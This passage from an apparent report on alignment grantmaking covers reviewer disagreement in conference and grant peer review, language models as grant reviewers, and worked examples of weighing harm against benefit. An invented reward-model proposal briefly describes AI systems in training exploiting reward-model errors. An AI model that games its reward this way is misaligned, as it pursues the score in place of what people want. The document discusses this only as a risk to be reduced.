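Suppose a panel scores two proposals picked at random, and the "better" one is the one that a very large group of similar reviewers would prefer. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve, a panel with a reliability of 0.2 scores the better proposal higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rises to 75% at a reliability of 0.5 and about 83% at 0.75. Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, and the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it.

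No small alignment fund can afford that for every proposal, nor does it need to. Almost any panel would make the same decision about the archive of failed experiments. The training method is harder to decide. Suppose that all the people the fund could ask would together put spillover at 12%, using the geometric mean of the odds, and that they differ as widely as the five invented reviewers. Two times in three, a panel of five would then estimate between about 6% and 23%, and a panel of 12 between about 8% and 18%. If harm counts double, the grant breaks even at about 17%, which is inside both ranges, so seven more reviewers would not settle the decision, but repeating the applicants' pilot on a larger model might.

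The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Alignment reviewers often know each other, read the same blogs and learned the field from the same few people. If they all overrate a certain kind of project, their scores will agree and the calculated reliability will be high. Adding a sixth reviewer from the same circle won't reveal the error.

### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran in 2014 and revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers.

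In the second experiment, in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). That rate is low partly because the conference rejects most papers, and committees can easily agree on those. Two committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

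In 24 cases, the reviewers on each committee agreed among themselves, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. So even when a fund manager sees three colleagues agree completely, another three might reach the opposite decision.

The committees' choices were more arbitrary when they were more selective. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its threshold as money ran short. If its scores followed the same pattern as the conference's, the higher threshold made its choice of grants more arbitrary.

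ICLR, another large AI conference, faces the opposite situation, a flood of submissions. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) analysed five years of its public first-round ratings in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. The number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027, while the estimated correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

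They then simulated the 2027 conference with an acceptance rate of 32%. A second run with fresh reviewers accepted only 47% of the same papers, and a paper in the top tenth had a one in four chance of rejection. ("Top" here means what many reviewers would think on average, since nobody can observe a paper's true quality.)

Reviewing became less reliable between 2023 and 2025 because the papers became more alike, with fewer clear successes and more near the cutoff. Reviewers of a single paper disagreed no more than before. In the model for 2027, most of the further decline came from fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with four levels instead of six, which together left 21% of the papers tied exactly at the cutoff. An alignment funder expecting a surge of money and applications could easily repeat both mistakes by asking its overloaded managers for fewer reviews on a simpler form.

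More reviews would have improved the conference's selections only slightly. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that going back from about 3.1 reviews per paper to 3.9 would raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%, and would take about 50 extra working years.

### Agreement that discussion creates

A natural response to all this disagreement is to put the reviewers in a room together. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, set up four panels with 42 experienced NIH reviewers, gave them applications from a shared pool of 25, and filmed the discussions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

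| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

(The panels began with more agreement between them than within them because the right-hand column compares averages of three reviewers. Spearman-Brown predicts 0.229 from a single-reviewer value of 0.090.)

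So discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart. Three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst, and 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 afterwards. In another case, all three assigned reviewers announced a 4, then changed to a 5 after the chair remarked that the panel had raised some pretty serious concerns for such a good score. A different panel gave the same application a 3.

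Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the fall in agreement between panels could be partly luck. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely changed agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Discussion seems to make panel members agree with each other, but does little to make them agree with other experts.

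Discussion may even make decisions worse. At ICLR, reviewers can change their ratings after the authors reply and the reviewers talk. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the typical changes without adding any new information about the papers. For 2025, the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. In real discussions, though, a reviewer who knows how AI companies train their models can correct a colleague who doesn't. A fund should hold discussions for that reason, with private estimates before and after, as in the IDEA procedure, but it shouldn't count the convergence as evidence.

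### Defect or diversity

Some disagreement is healthy. A fund that asks an engineer, an economist and a security expert about a proposal presumably wants three different opinions, and if they always agreed, one reviewer would be enough. Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores at NeurIPS was opinion that other reviewers didn't share, even after correcting for harsh and generous scorers. They warn against trying to remove this variation. Two committees that picked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. When committees do make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

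Reviewers of the medical grants agreed most about the quality of the applicant, but Forscher and colleagues suspect that they were counting publications and past grants. An alignment fund could get similarly misleading agreement by asking whether the applicant is well known in the field.

Agencies that fund the proposals with the highest average ratings will also tend to pass over novel ideas, because these are less likely to get consistently high ratings (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023, *Choose Your Moments*).

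Hesselberg and colleagues accept that disagreement can be legitimate but deny that this solves the funder's problem. If another set of equally good reviewers would probably have reversed the decision, the outcome depended on who reviewed the proposal, whatever the reason for the disagreement. They are right about the final decision. The two positions are compatible if a fund keeps its reviewers diverse, asks them narrower questions, and uses enough of them that the choice of reviewers doesn't decide the result. Where that is too expensive, Forscher and colleagues suggest a lottery among the sound proposals.

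### Whether scores predict results

Low agreement would matter less if the average score still identified the best work. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared papers' scores with their citation counts. Among 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but had trouble identifying strong ones.

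Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* *Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* is about projects that had won funding, and its title gives the result. (Looking only at winners makes any correlation smaller, for the same reason that removing hopeless proposals lowers reliability.)

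These studies don't show that reviewers are good at spotting harmful projects, because the weak proposals in them were mostly sloppy or dull, and a dangerous alignment project may be neither. The invented training method, for example, comes from a strong researcher and would probably score very well. Citations are also a bad measure of success here, because a method that AI companies adopt for their products will collect plenty of them even if it does more harm than good.

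### When reviewers look for harm

The grant studies above measured agreement about scientific merit. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment also recorded agreement about ethical concerns, which is closer to what an alignment funder needs. Reviewers could flag a paper for an ethics review over concerns such as privacy problems, discrimination or inappropriate applications. One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists.

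The committees gave the same answer on 96% of papers, but only because they flagged so few. Random flagging at the same rates would have produced 95% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This could mean either that the committees missed most of the problem papers or that most of their flags were false alarms. If every flag was justified and the committees found problems independently, each caught only about one in seven of the papers it should have, and together they found 42 of about 170. Beygelzimer and colleagues blame uncertainty about which papers to flag, which could cause both mistakes. The flags also covered ethics in general, so a funder could learn little from them about, for example, capability spillover.

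For this kind of search, the number of reviewers matters in a different way. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing a real danger, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless proposal:

| Reviewers | Somebody notices the real danger | Somebody raises a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 12 | 93% | 46% |

Averaging would lose most of this benefit, so it is better to let a single flag trigger a closer look. A false alarm then leads to a few hours of extra review rather than the rejection of a good proposal.

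A separate question is whether reviewers should learn of one reviewer's alarm before giving their own answers. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues ran experiments in two real grant competitions at a research university, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. They showed evaluators scores from others that were either higher or lower than their own. Low scores had more influence than high ones. Roberto (2022), in *Negativity Bias*, quotes their conclusion that sharing information among evaluators can make funding decisions more conservative.

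A funder worried about harm may want one reviewer who has spotted a danger to be able to sway the rest, but a reviewer who has misread the proposal would sway them too. Reviewers should therefore make their estimates privately before discussing the proposal. When they share a worry, they should give the reason for it, which the others can check, and leave out their estimates.

Replies from applicants seem to raise scores. At ICLR in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of their ratings after the authors' replies and the discussion, and lowered 1.5%. An alignment fund that invites applicants to answer concerns about spillover should expect its most worried reviewers to soften, and should ask any who do what new evidence changed their mind.

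A fund can measure how far its reviewers agree on harm by having two of them independently estimate the chance of spillover for each proposal in a set. The set needs to be large. If the true reliability is 0.25, an estimate from 30 proposals will typically be off by about 0.17, and one from 100 by about 0.09. The set should also include some plainly risky proposals, invented if necessary, because if nearly all of them are safe, reliability will come out low however good the reviewers are.

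### One institute, three verdicts

Alignment funders rarely publish the separate opinions behind a grant. An exception is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which shows what three groups of reviewers recommended for each successful applicant. The main track had six reviewers. The other two, called Freedom and Fairness, had three each. Some of the results were:

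| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 |

In the first row, one track wanted to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on the danger from advanced AI, over 30 times as much as another did. Of these four organisations, only the AI evaluator METR got similar and substantial sums from two tracks.

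These three figures do not measure the same thing. The tracks had different aims, although their reviewers often looked at applications outside their own track. They also recommended very different totals. The Fairness track gave out a total of $1.8 million, so it could hardly have matched $1,561,000 for one institute. Reviewers in this system state how valuable additional money would be, so a low figure may mean that the reviewer expected someone else to fund the work. Two of the six main-track reviewers, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help to run the institute. If they stayed out of that decision, the main track's figure would be lower for a reason unrelated to merit.

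Above all, a zero doesn't mean "harmful". A reviewer would have entered zero either because they thought the institute was doing damage or because they thought it was fine but had better uses for the money. The fund adds an asterisk to a recommendation for each reviewer who publicly disowns it. Zig Zag Technology got one, and Ovelle Bio got two along with a recommendation of $667,000. But the asterisks come without reasons, and the table doesn't show private objections.

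The fund says that its system favours projects that at least one reviewer is excited about, and that the results don't represent an average opinion. This is a sensible way to use disagreement about benefits, but it is risky when reviewers disagree about harm, because the most enthusiastic reviewer may be the one who has missed the danger. Adding a separate column for each reviewer's estimate of harm would take very little work and would make the table far more useful to other funders.

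### Language models as grant reviewers

AI systems could supply extra reviews cheaply, and two studies from 2026 compared them with human grant reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested several medium-sized models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. It used models that a funder could run on its own computers, since proposals are confidential. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' average score. The best model reached 0.33, about half the correlation between human reviewers.

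That best result came from the titles and summaries alone. A model that does no better with the full text may be responding to fashionable topics and confident writing, which would be little help in finding a flaw in the details. But these models were small by late 2026 standards, and they were judging medicine from 30 years ago.

Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a more careful system that splits a funder's criteria into 228 checks, has a model answer each one with evidence from the application, and combines the answers into a draft review. On 35 applications from non-profit organisations, its agreement with the original human reviewers was 0.29 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. Its scores were also 0.57 points too high on a five-point scale.

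The foundation's reviewers then assessed the same applications again with the system's drafts to hand, and their agreement with the system rose to 0.58. Some of that increase may be real improvement, because the drafts pointed to evidence that a busy reader could have missed, but some is surely anchoring. Agreement with a simpler system was only 0.33 in this round, but the reviewers hadn't been shown that system's drafts. A fund that wants an independent opinion from its staff should show them the AI review only after they have written their own.

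The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses language models to sort applications, with a safeguard that alignment funders could copy. Sandström and Thelwall explain that two human experts take a quick look at the lowest-scoring proposals, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also judge it weak. When screening for harm, the danger is that a model will score a harmful proposal too highly and let it pass. To catch such proposals, a fund would do better to use the model to supplement its reviewers, by having it list ways the project could backfire and having a person check the list.

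Neither study tested whether models can do this. A fund could test it by hiding known dangers in a few proposals and counting how many the model finds. The fund would need to invent the dangers or use very recent ones, because a model's training data may show how older research turned out. For example, any current model was trained on text about ChatGPT, so it could easily identify the danger in a 2017 proposal to train AI systems from human feedback.

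## Weighting harm against benefit, with a worked example

Reviewers who agree on the chance that a method will speed up AI can still disagree about how bad that would be, or about whether a unit of harm should count for more than a unit of good. So the fund needs a single unit for both good and bad effects, and a harm weight, which is the number it multiplies expected harm by before subtracting the result from expected benefit.

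### Choosing a unit

The broadest unit for comparing harm and benefit is a change in the probability of an AI catastrophe. Spillover, misuse and false assurance matter mainly because they make a catastrophe more likely, and good alignment research makes one less likely. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) reports that researchers typically expect an effective project to lower existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). At the top of that range, $1 million would lower the probability by one in a million.

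Using this unit means treating all catastrophes as equally bad. Clatterbuck, a philosopher speaking for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that a long future under something like an AI dictatorship may be worse than extinction. A project that makes AI more obedient could make extinction less likely and dictatorship more likely, and a single probability of catastrophe would not show that trade-off.

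The size of the change also depends on how high the risk already is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, most of it early on. The move cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. It removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases, but a pessimist would credit it with 24 percentage points and an optimist with 11. A fund can avoid this discrepancy by giving every reviewer the same background probability.

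Months are an easier unit to picture, and a reviewer can ask how many months sooner powerful AI would arrive because of a project and how many months of safety progress the project would add. But subtracting one from the other assumes that a lost month exactly cancels a gained one. In Gan's model, some danger builds up with every month that a powerful system is in use, and some comes with each step up in capability, regardless of pace. Slowing down increases the total danger of the first kind and leaves the second unchanged, unless safety researchers use the extra time to learn something. Months also can't measure the harm from false assurance, since a misleading test may not change any dates.

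The probability of catastrophe is therefore the better common unit, and acceleration can be estimated in months and then converted to it. Suppose the fund decides that losing a month of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Bringing powerful AI forward by six hours then raises it by about eight in a million, and by a day, about 33 in a million. The 0.1 is a guess, but reviewers can use it to check whether their other guesses are consistent. If a reviewer accepts it and thinks a grant would lower the risk by one in a million if it worked but might bring AI forward by a day, they have to believe that the possible harm is about 33 times the possible benefit.

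### An hour or four days

An online argument about Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI shows how people can talk past each other about weights. A critic wrote that the grant could be strongly net negative even if it contributed only 0.001% to speeding up the AI race. A defender replied that if the grant made the whole race 0.001% faster but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, that would be an extremely good trade.

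The defender fixes the facts by supposition, so anyone who still objects has to object to how harm is weighed against benefit. The critic first disputed the facts, saying that the real speed-up was probably far larger than 0.001%. But the critic also offered a rough weighting, guessing that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, and admitted that a decent counterargument might reverse this.

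These percentages are hard to judge until they are converted into time. If powerful AI is ten years away, 0.001% of that time is 53 minutes and 0.1% is about three and a half days. The defender thinks 5% more focus is worth much more than an hour, and the critic thinks it is worth less than four days. They may disagree about the weights, but what they have said so far is compatible.

A fund whose reviewers argue like this should ask each of them for a break-even point, the longest acceleration they would accept in return for the extra focus. If the answers are a day and a month, better evidence about how much the grant sped up OpenAI won't resolve their disagreement. The fund would also have to define "5% more focused", which could mean 5% more of the staff or of the computing power.

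### Should harm count for more?

Plain expected value uses a harm weight of 1. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* compares two imaginary $1 million grants. One has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth 20 units, half as much. With a harm weight of 2, the second grant would be worth nothing.

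Irreversibility is a better argument for waiting than for giving harm a higher weight. A catastrophe may be permanent, but the one that a good grant prevents would have been just as permanent. If the harm and the benefit are both changes in the probability of the same event, an increase of one in a million exactly cancels a decrease of one in a million. Waiting helps because a fund that turns a method down can usually pay for it next year, but can't withdraw the method once it is published. The fund should therefore compare funding now with funding later, and estimate what it would learn in between, instead of multiplying every harm by 1.5.

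Consent is a stronger argument. Most people think it is worse to injure a stranger than to fail to prevent an equally bad injury, and the people a grant might endanger never agreed to the risk. The reply is that they didn't agree to the danger from AI companies either, and a fund that does nothing leaves them exposed to it. Evidence can't settle this disagreement, but consent is the best reason to give harm a weight above 1, because nothing else in the calculation accounts for it.

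Applicants are surely optimistic, which is a reason to lower the estimated benefit. Others want to raise the harm weight instead. Multiplying harm by 1.5 has the same effect on whether the score is positive or negative as dividing the benefit by 1.5. A fund that cuts an applicant's 45% chance of success to 30%, and then uses a harm weight of 1.5 for the same reason, has therefore corrected for optimism twice.

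Some funders simply dislike risk. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates three attitudes that often go under that name:

- Some people want above all to avoid the worst states of the world. This usually favours work on preventing catastrophes, although it also makes a chance of causing one count for more.
- Some want their own money to make a difference, and hate to think that it did nothing or did harm.
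- Some dislike bets whose probabilities nobody knows.

Even a slight desire to make a difference made the riskier projects for preventing extinction look worse than doing nothing. The safer projects still looked better than doing nothing if the desire was slight, but not if it was moderate. A choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000 illustrates the scale. Plain expected value favours the gamble once the chance is above 1%. In one of the models, someone who would take the gamble only if the chance was at least 3% would not donate to any of the extinction projects that Rethink Priorities considered.

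This attitude seems hard to defend in a funder because it concerns the funder's own record. The people at risk care how likely a catastrophe is, not whose grant changed the odds. Clatterbuck has also become less inclined towards it, and more averse to unknown probabilities, after seeing how much the results depended on precise settings that nobody had information about.

A fund should start with a harm weight of 1, correct for optimism by adjusting the probabilities, and raise the weight only for a moral reason it is willing to publish. It should also check what a higher weight would rule out. If a project's good and bad effects would be equally large, the break-even weight is the chance of good divided by the chance of harm. A project with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm has a break-even weight of 1.5. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager doubted that many actions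 have more than a 60 or 70% chance of doing good, so a fund with a harm weight of 2 might find very little to support.

### Questions that reveal the weights

Few funders could say how much weight they give harm against benefit, but they can answer questions about particular choices. Take an invented proposal to make reward models more accurate. The reward model is the part of RLHF that predicts people's choices. Where it is wrong, the AI system in training can learn to exploit the error instead of doing what people want. A more accurate reward model would have fewer errors to exploit, but it would also make AI products better, and developers might trust it on tasks where it still fails.

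With swing weighting, reviewers might score the full change in each effect like this:

| Change | Points | Size (chances in a million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large developer wrongly drops a week of safety testing from one release. | 100 | 20 |
| Leading developers' systems exploit reward errors 5% less often. | 50 | 10 |
| Powerful AI arrives six hours sooner. | 40 | 8 |

The points give only ratios, so the last column also needs an anchor, which here is the earlier guess that six hours raises the chance of catastrophe by about eight in a million. If six hours is too short to judge, the fund can ask about six months and scale the answer down, although that assumes harm grows in proportion to time. Reviewers should estimate only how much each change affects the chance of catastrophe. If they add points to the harms because causing harm is wrong, and the fund then applies a harm weight,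 the same moral view is counted twice.

Medical researchers also try to find the highest risk a person would accept for a given benefit. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, Simons, Janssen and colleagues (2022) asked 289 close relatives of patients to imagine that they had a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years, and that a treatment would cut this to 20%. The survey then raised the risk of one side effect until the person refused the treatment, or lowered it until they accepted.

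On average, people would accept a 29% risk of mild side effects, a 9% risk of a serious infection, or a 0.85% risk of a serious side effect that might be permanent. Accepting a 0.85% risk for a 40-point reduction in the risk of arthritis implies that one such side effect is about as bad as 47 cases of arthritis. These averages are uncertain because the survey never offered risks above 10%, 5% and 0.1%, respectively, so they must depend on extrapolation for people who accepted even the highest risk offered.

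Regulators use such answers. In January 2015 the FDA considered evidence on patients' preferences for the first time when it approved an obesity device, according to RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*. *Incorporating patient preference evidence into regulatory decision making* describes the study behind it, in which even a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of their weight and keep it off for five years before accepting a 0.01% chance of dying from the device. The FDA has since updated its guidance on this kind of evidence (FDA, 2026).

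A fund could estimate how heavily a manager weights harm by asking, "Suppose a method has a 30% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by ten in a million, and no chance of creating false assurance. Would you fund it if it also had a 5% chance of bringing powerful AI six hours closer? What about 10%, or 20%?" The expected benefit is 3 units (30% of 10), and the harm would be 8 units if it happened. A manager who weights harm and benefit equally would stop funding the method when the chance of harm reached 37.5% (3 / 8). A manager who stops at 25% has a harm weight of 1.5, because 3 / (0.25 × 8) = 1.5.

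It is a mistake to ask about each harm alone and then accept all the answers together. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that patients have to take a treatment's risks as a bundle, and calculate which combinations they would accept. For the reward-model method, plain expected value tolerates a 37.5% chance of acceleration if there is no false assurance, or a 15% chance of false assurance if there is no acceleration. With both at once, the expected harm would be twice the benefit. The acceptable combinations are those where

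> 8 × chance of acceleration + 20 × chance of false assurance ≤ 3

so a 5% chance of false assurance leaves room for at most a 25% chance of acceleration.

The relatives in the arthritis study answered for themselves, which a fund's managers can't do. A fund that wants to know what risks the public would accept could survey the public in the same way.

### How Rethink Priorities models backfire

Rethink Priorities published a model in 2023 that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Each run of the model draws the critical events at random, so a run can end with the full benefit, no benefit, or harm. A simpler model would allow for failure by reducing a project's value, for example by 30% if it had a 30% chance of failing, but this would hide the cases where the project backfires.

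The model's placeholder values for a very large AI safety project gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. If there was an effect, it had a 30% chance of being harmful, and the harm was 30% as large as the benefit would have been. About 1.9% of runs therefore do good and 0.8% do harm, and the expected value turns negative only if harm is weighted more than about 7.8 times as heavily as an equal-sized benefit. The team advised users to put very little trust in these defaults. That advice is wise, because the break-even weight falls to 2.3 if the harm is assumed to be as large as the benefit.

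The average value of work on existential risk, with a long future in view, switched between positive and negative from one batch of 150,000 runs to the next, and settled only after billions of runs. A few runs in which humanity survives and spreads through space contribute most of the value. Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, explains that its current model largely assumes a temporary "time of perils", after which the risk falls and a very long future becomes likely. Without that assumption, preventing a catastrophe now would be worth much less. An alignment fund that scores proposals by how much they change the probability of catastrophe can mostly ignore the assumption, because a longer future increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion.

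Rethink Priorities released its current Donor Compass model in May 2026, together with a fund that follows its recommendations. The model scores each charitable fund under eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to significant extra weight on avoiding harm. *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which a fund for AI work scores +1.1 × 10³⁰ under plain expected value but −2.7 × 10³¹ under an attitude that gives little weight to the best 2.5% of outcomes. Most of the good is in those rare outcomes, and they only narrowly outweigh the harm in the rest. This attitude still gives the worst outcomes full weight, so a funder who adopts it out of distrust for extreme estimates should have a reason for discounting only the favorable ones.

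The model also has a gap that matters to an alignment fund expecting a surge of money. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, each extra dollar does less good as funding grows, but the model doesn't distinguish between projects becoming less likely to succeed and projects becoming more likely to backfire. With a harm weight of 1, losing 0.4 units of benefit lowers a grant's score as much as adding 0.4 units of harm. With a weight of 1.5, the lost benefit still lowers the score by 0.4, but the added harm lowers it by 0.6.

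### Scoring the reward-model proposal

The invented applicants want $3 million. One unit is one chance in a million of catastrophe, and the sizes come from the swing weights.

| Effect | Probability | Size | Harm weight 1 | Harm weight 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0.3 | 10 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Acceleration | 0.2 | 8 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| False assurance | 0.05 | 20 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Score | | | +0.4 | −0.9 |

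The score turns negative when the harm weight exceeds 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15. The fund therefore only has to decide whether harm should count for at least 15% more than benefit, since weights of 1.5 and 2 both give a negative score. A slightly lower chance of success can also erase the positive score. With a harm weight of 1, the score falls to zero if that chance is 26% instead of 30%, and no reviewer can tell those apart.

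(The fund also has to say what the weight applies to. If it counts only the net harm in cases where the grant leaves the world worse off, a speed-up that comes with a larger success carries no penalty, and the sign changes at about 1.20.)

Suppose the 20% chance of acceleration is the mean of five estimates, and that they are the same five as for the training method: 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 53%. The result then depends on how the fund combines them:

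| Pooling rule | Chance of acceleration | Harm weight 1 | Harm weight 1.5 | Harm weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 20% | +0.4 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.4% | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Median | 10% | +1.2 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

At a harm weight of 1.5, the three rules give a rejection, a tie and an approval. One could conclude from this that the fund should spend its next meeting on the harm weight and the pooling rule.

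Raising the harm weight from 1 to 1.5 would not change any of the five reviewers' decisions. With everything else fixed, the grant breaks even at a 25% chance of acceleration if the weight is 1, and at 12.5% if it is 1.5. Three reviewers put the chance below 12.5%, so they would make the grant at either weight, and the other two put it above 25%, so they would refuse it. The weight affects the decision only if the fund uses the pooled estimate, which is a compromise that may not represent any reviewer's opinion. Asking why the two groups differ would help the fund more than choosing between the weights.

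### Varying the inputs

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. With a harm weight of 1 and some invented ranges, the score moves as follows:

| Input | Range | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of acceleration | 2% to 53% | +1.8 to −2.2 |
| Benefit of success | 5 to 15 | −1.1 to +1.9 |
| Chance of success | 20% to 40% | −0.6 to +1.4 |
| Harm from acceleration | 4 to 12 | +1.2 to −0.4 |
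| Chance of false assurance | 2% to 8% | +1.0 to −0.2 |
| Harm from false assurance | 10 to 30 | +0.9 to −0.1 |

Changing any one input alone can make the score negative. The chance of acceleration affects the score most, and a pilot study could also reduce uncertainty about it more than about any other input.

The inputs could all be wrong at once, so the fund should vary them together as well. Analysts usually do this with thousands of random draws, but a small example can cover every combination. Take the five reviewers' estimates for acceleration, and the lowest, middle and highest values for each of the other inputs. That makes 1,215 runs:

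| Harm weight | Average score | Runs below zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.4 | 38% |
| 1.5 | −0.9 | 55% |
| 2 | −2.2 | 66% |

Each run produces an expected value, so the 38% is how often inputs within these ranges would lead a plain expected-value funder to refuse the grant, not the chance that the grant will do harm. To get the chance of net harm, the fund must also simulate whether each event happens, as Rethink Priorities does. With the original estimates and independent events, the grant leaves the world worse off 18% of the time, better off 29% and unchanged 53%. "The share of runs below zero" could refer to either the 38% or the 18%, so funders who report it have to specify which one they mean, along with the harm weight and the ranges.

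The fund should also split the runs by reviewer. At a harm weight of 1, 12% of the runs that use the most relaxed reviewer's estimate score below zero, compared with 82% of those that use the most worried reviewer's. The overall 38% mostly measures how much the reviewers disagree, and it would change if the fund asked a different five people.

These runs treat the inputs as unrelated, but people who think acceleration is likely may also have reasons to think it would be large. Suppose the five reviewers, from the most relaxed to the most worried, put the harm from acceleration at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 units. The average harm is still 8 and the average probability still 20%, but the expected harm rises from 1.6 to 2.1, and the score falls from +0.4 to −0.1. Rethink Priorities found in its own model that an overlooked link of this sort, between the chance of backfire and the amount at stake, could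 make work on existential risk look massively harmful.

The ranges are a bigger problem. The harm from acceleration ranges from 4 to 12 units here, but informed people differed by a factor of about ten over how far RLHF brought AI forward. If the harm is equally likely to be 0.8, 8 or 80 units, its average is about 30 and the score is −3.9. If the benefit is just as uncertain, and equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, the score becomes +4.2. Neither change reflects new evidence about the method. The highest values dominate the averages, so the choice of upper limits largely determines the score.

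Rethink Priorities defends putting numbers on such things because a 1% chance and a 0.001% chance are very different, and people who don't write down a figure may not know which they believe. Its *Frequently asked questions* also accepts that a single precise answer can look more certain than it is, and asks readers to treat the model's output as a best current answer, not a measurement. The reward-model grant's score is best reported as "close to zero", together with the break-even harm weight of 1.15 and the five estimates of acceleration. A score of +0.6 for a rival proposal, based on the same kind of guesses, would not justify calling it the better grant.

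## Deciding whether to fund, and on what conditions

When reviewers disagree about a proposal, whether the fund approves it can depend on the decision rule it uses. In an invented example, each reviewer scores five proposals on the −5 to +5 scale that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers used, and estimates the chance that each grant would leave the world worse off.

| Proposal | Reviewers' scores | Average | Median | Chance of net harm (mean estimate) |
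| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive of failed experiments | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1% |
| Unusual theory of how AI systems form goals | 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 2% |
| Safety test for new models | −3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 12% |
| New training method | −4, −1, 4, 4, 5 | 1.6 | 4 | 23% |
| Toolkit for long-running AI agents | −4, −3, −2, 0, 5 | −0.8 | −2 | 40% |

Five plausible rules fund five different sets:

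| Rule | Archive | Theory | Safety test | Training method | Toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of at least 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median of at least 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Veto: average of at least 1, and nobody below zero | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| One champion: any score of 4 or more | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cap: average of at least 1, and at most a 15% chance of net harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

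The champion rule rejects the archive, the safest of the five proposals, because no reviewer is very enthusiastic about it. It funds the toolkit, which three of the five reviewers think is harmful. The median again doesn't reflect how alarmed the minority is. A veto gives the minority too much weight, because a single false alarm can block a harmless proposal.

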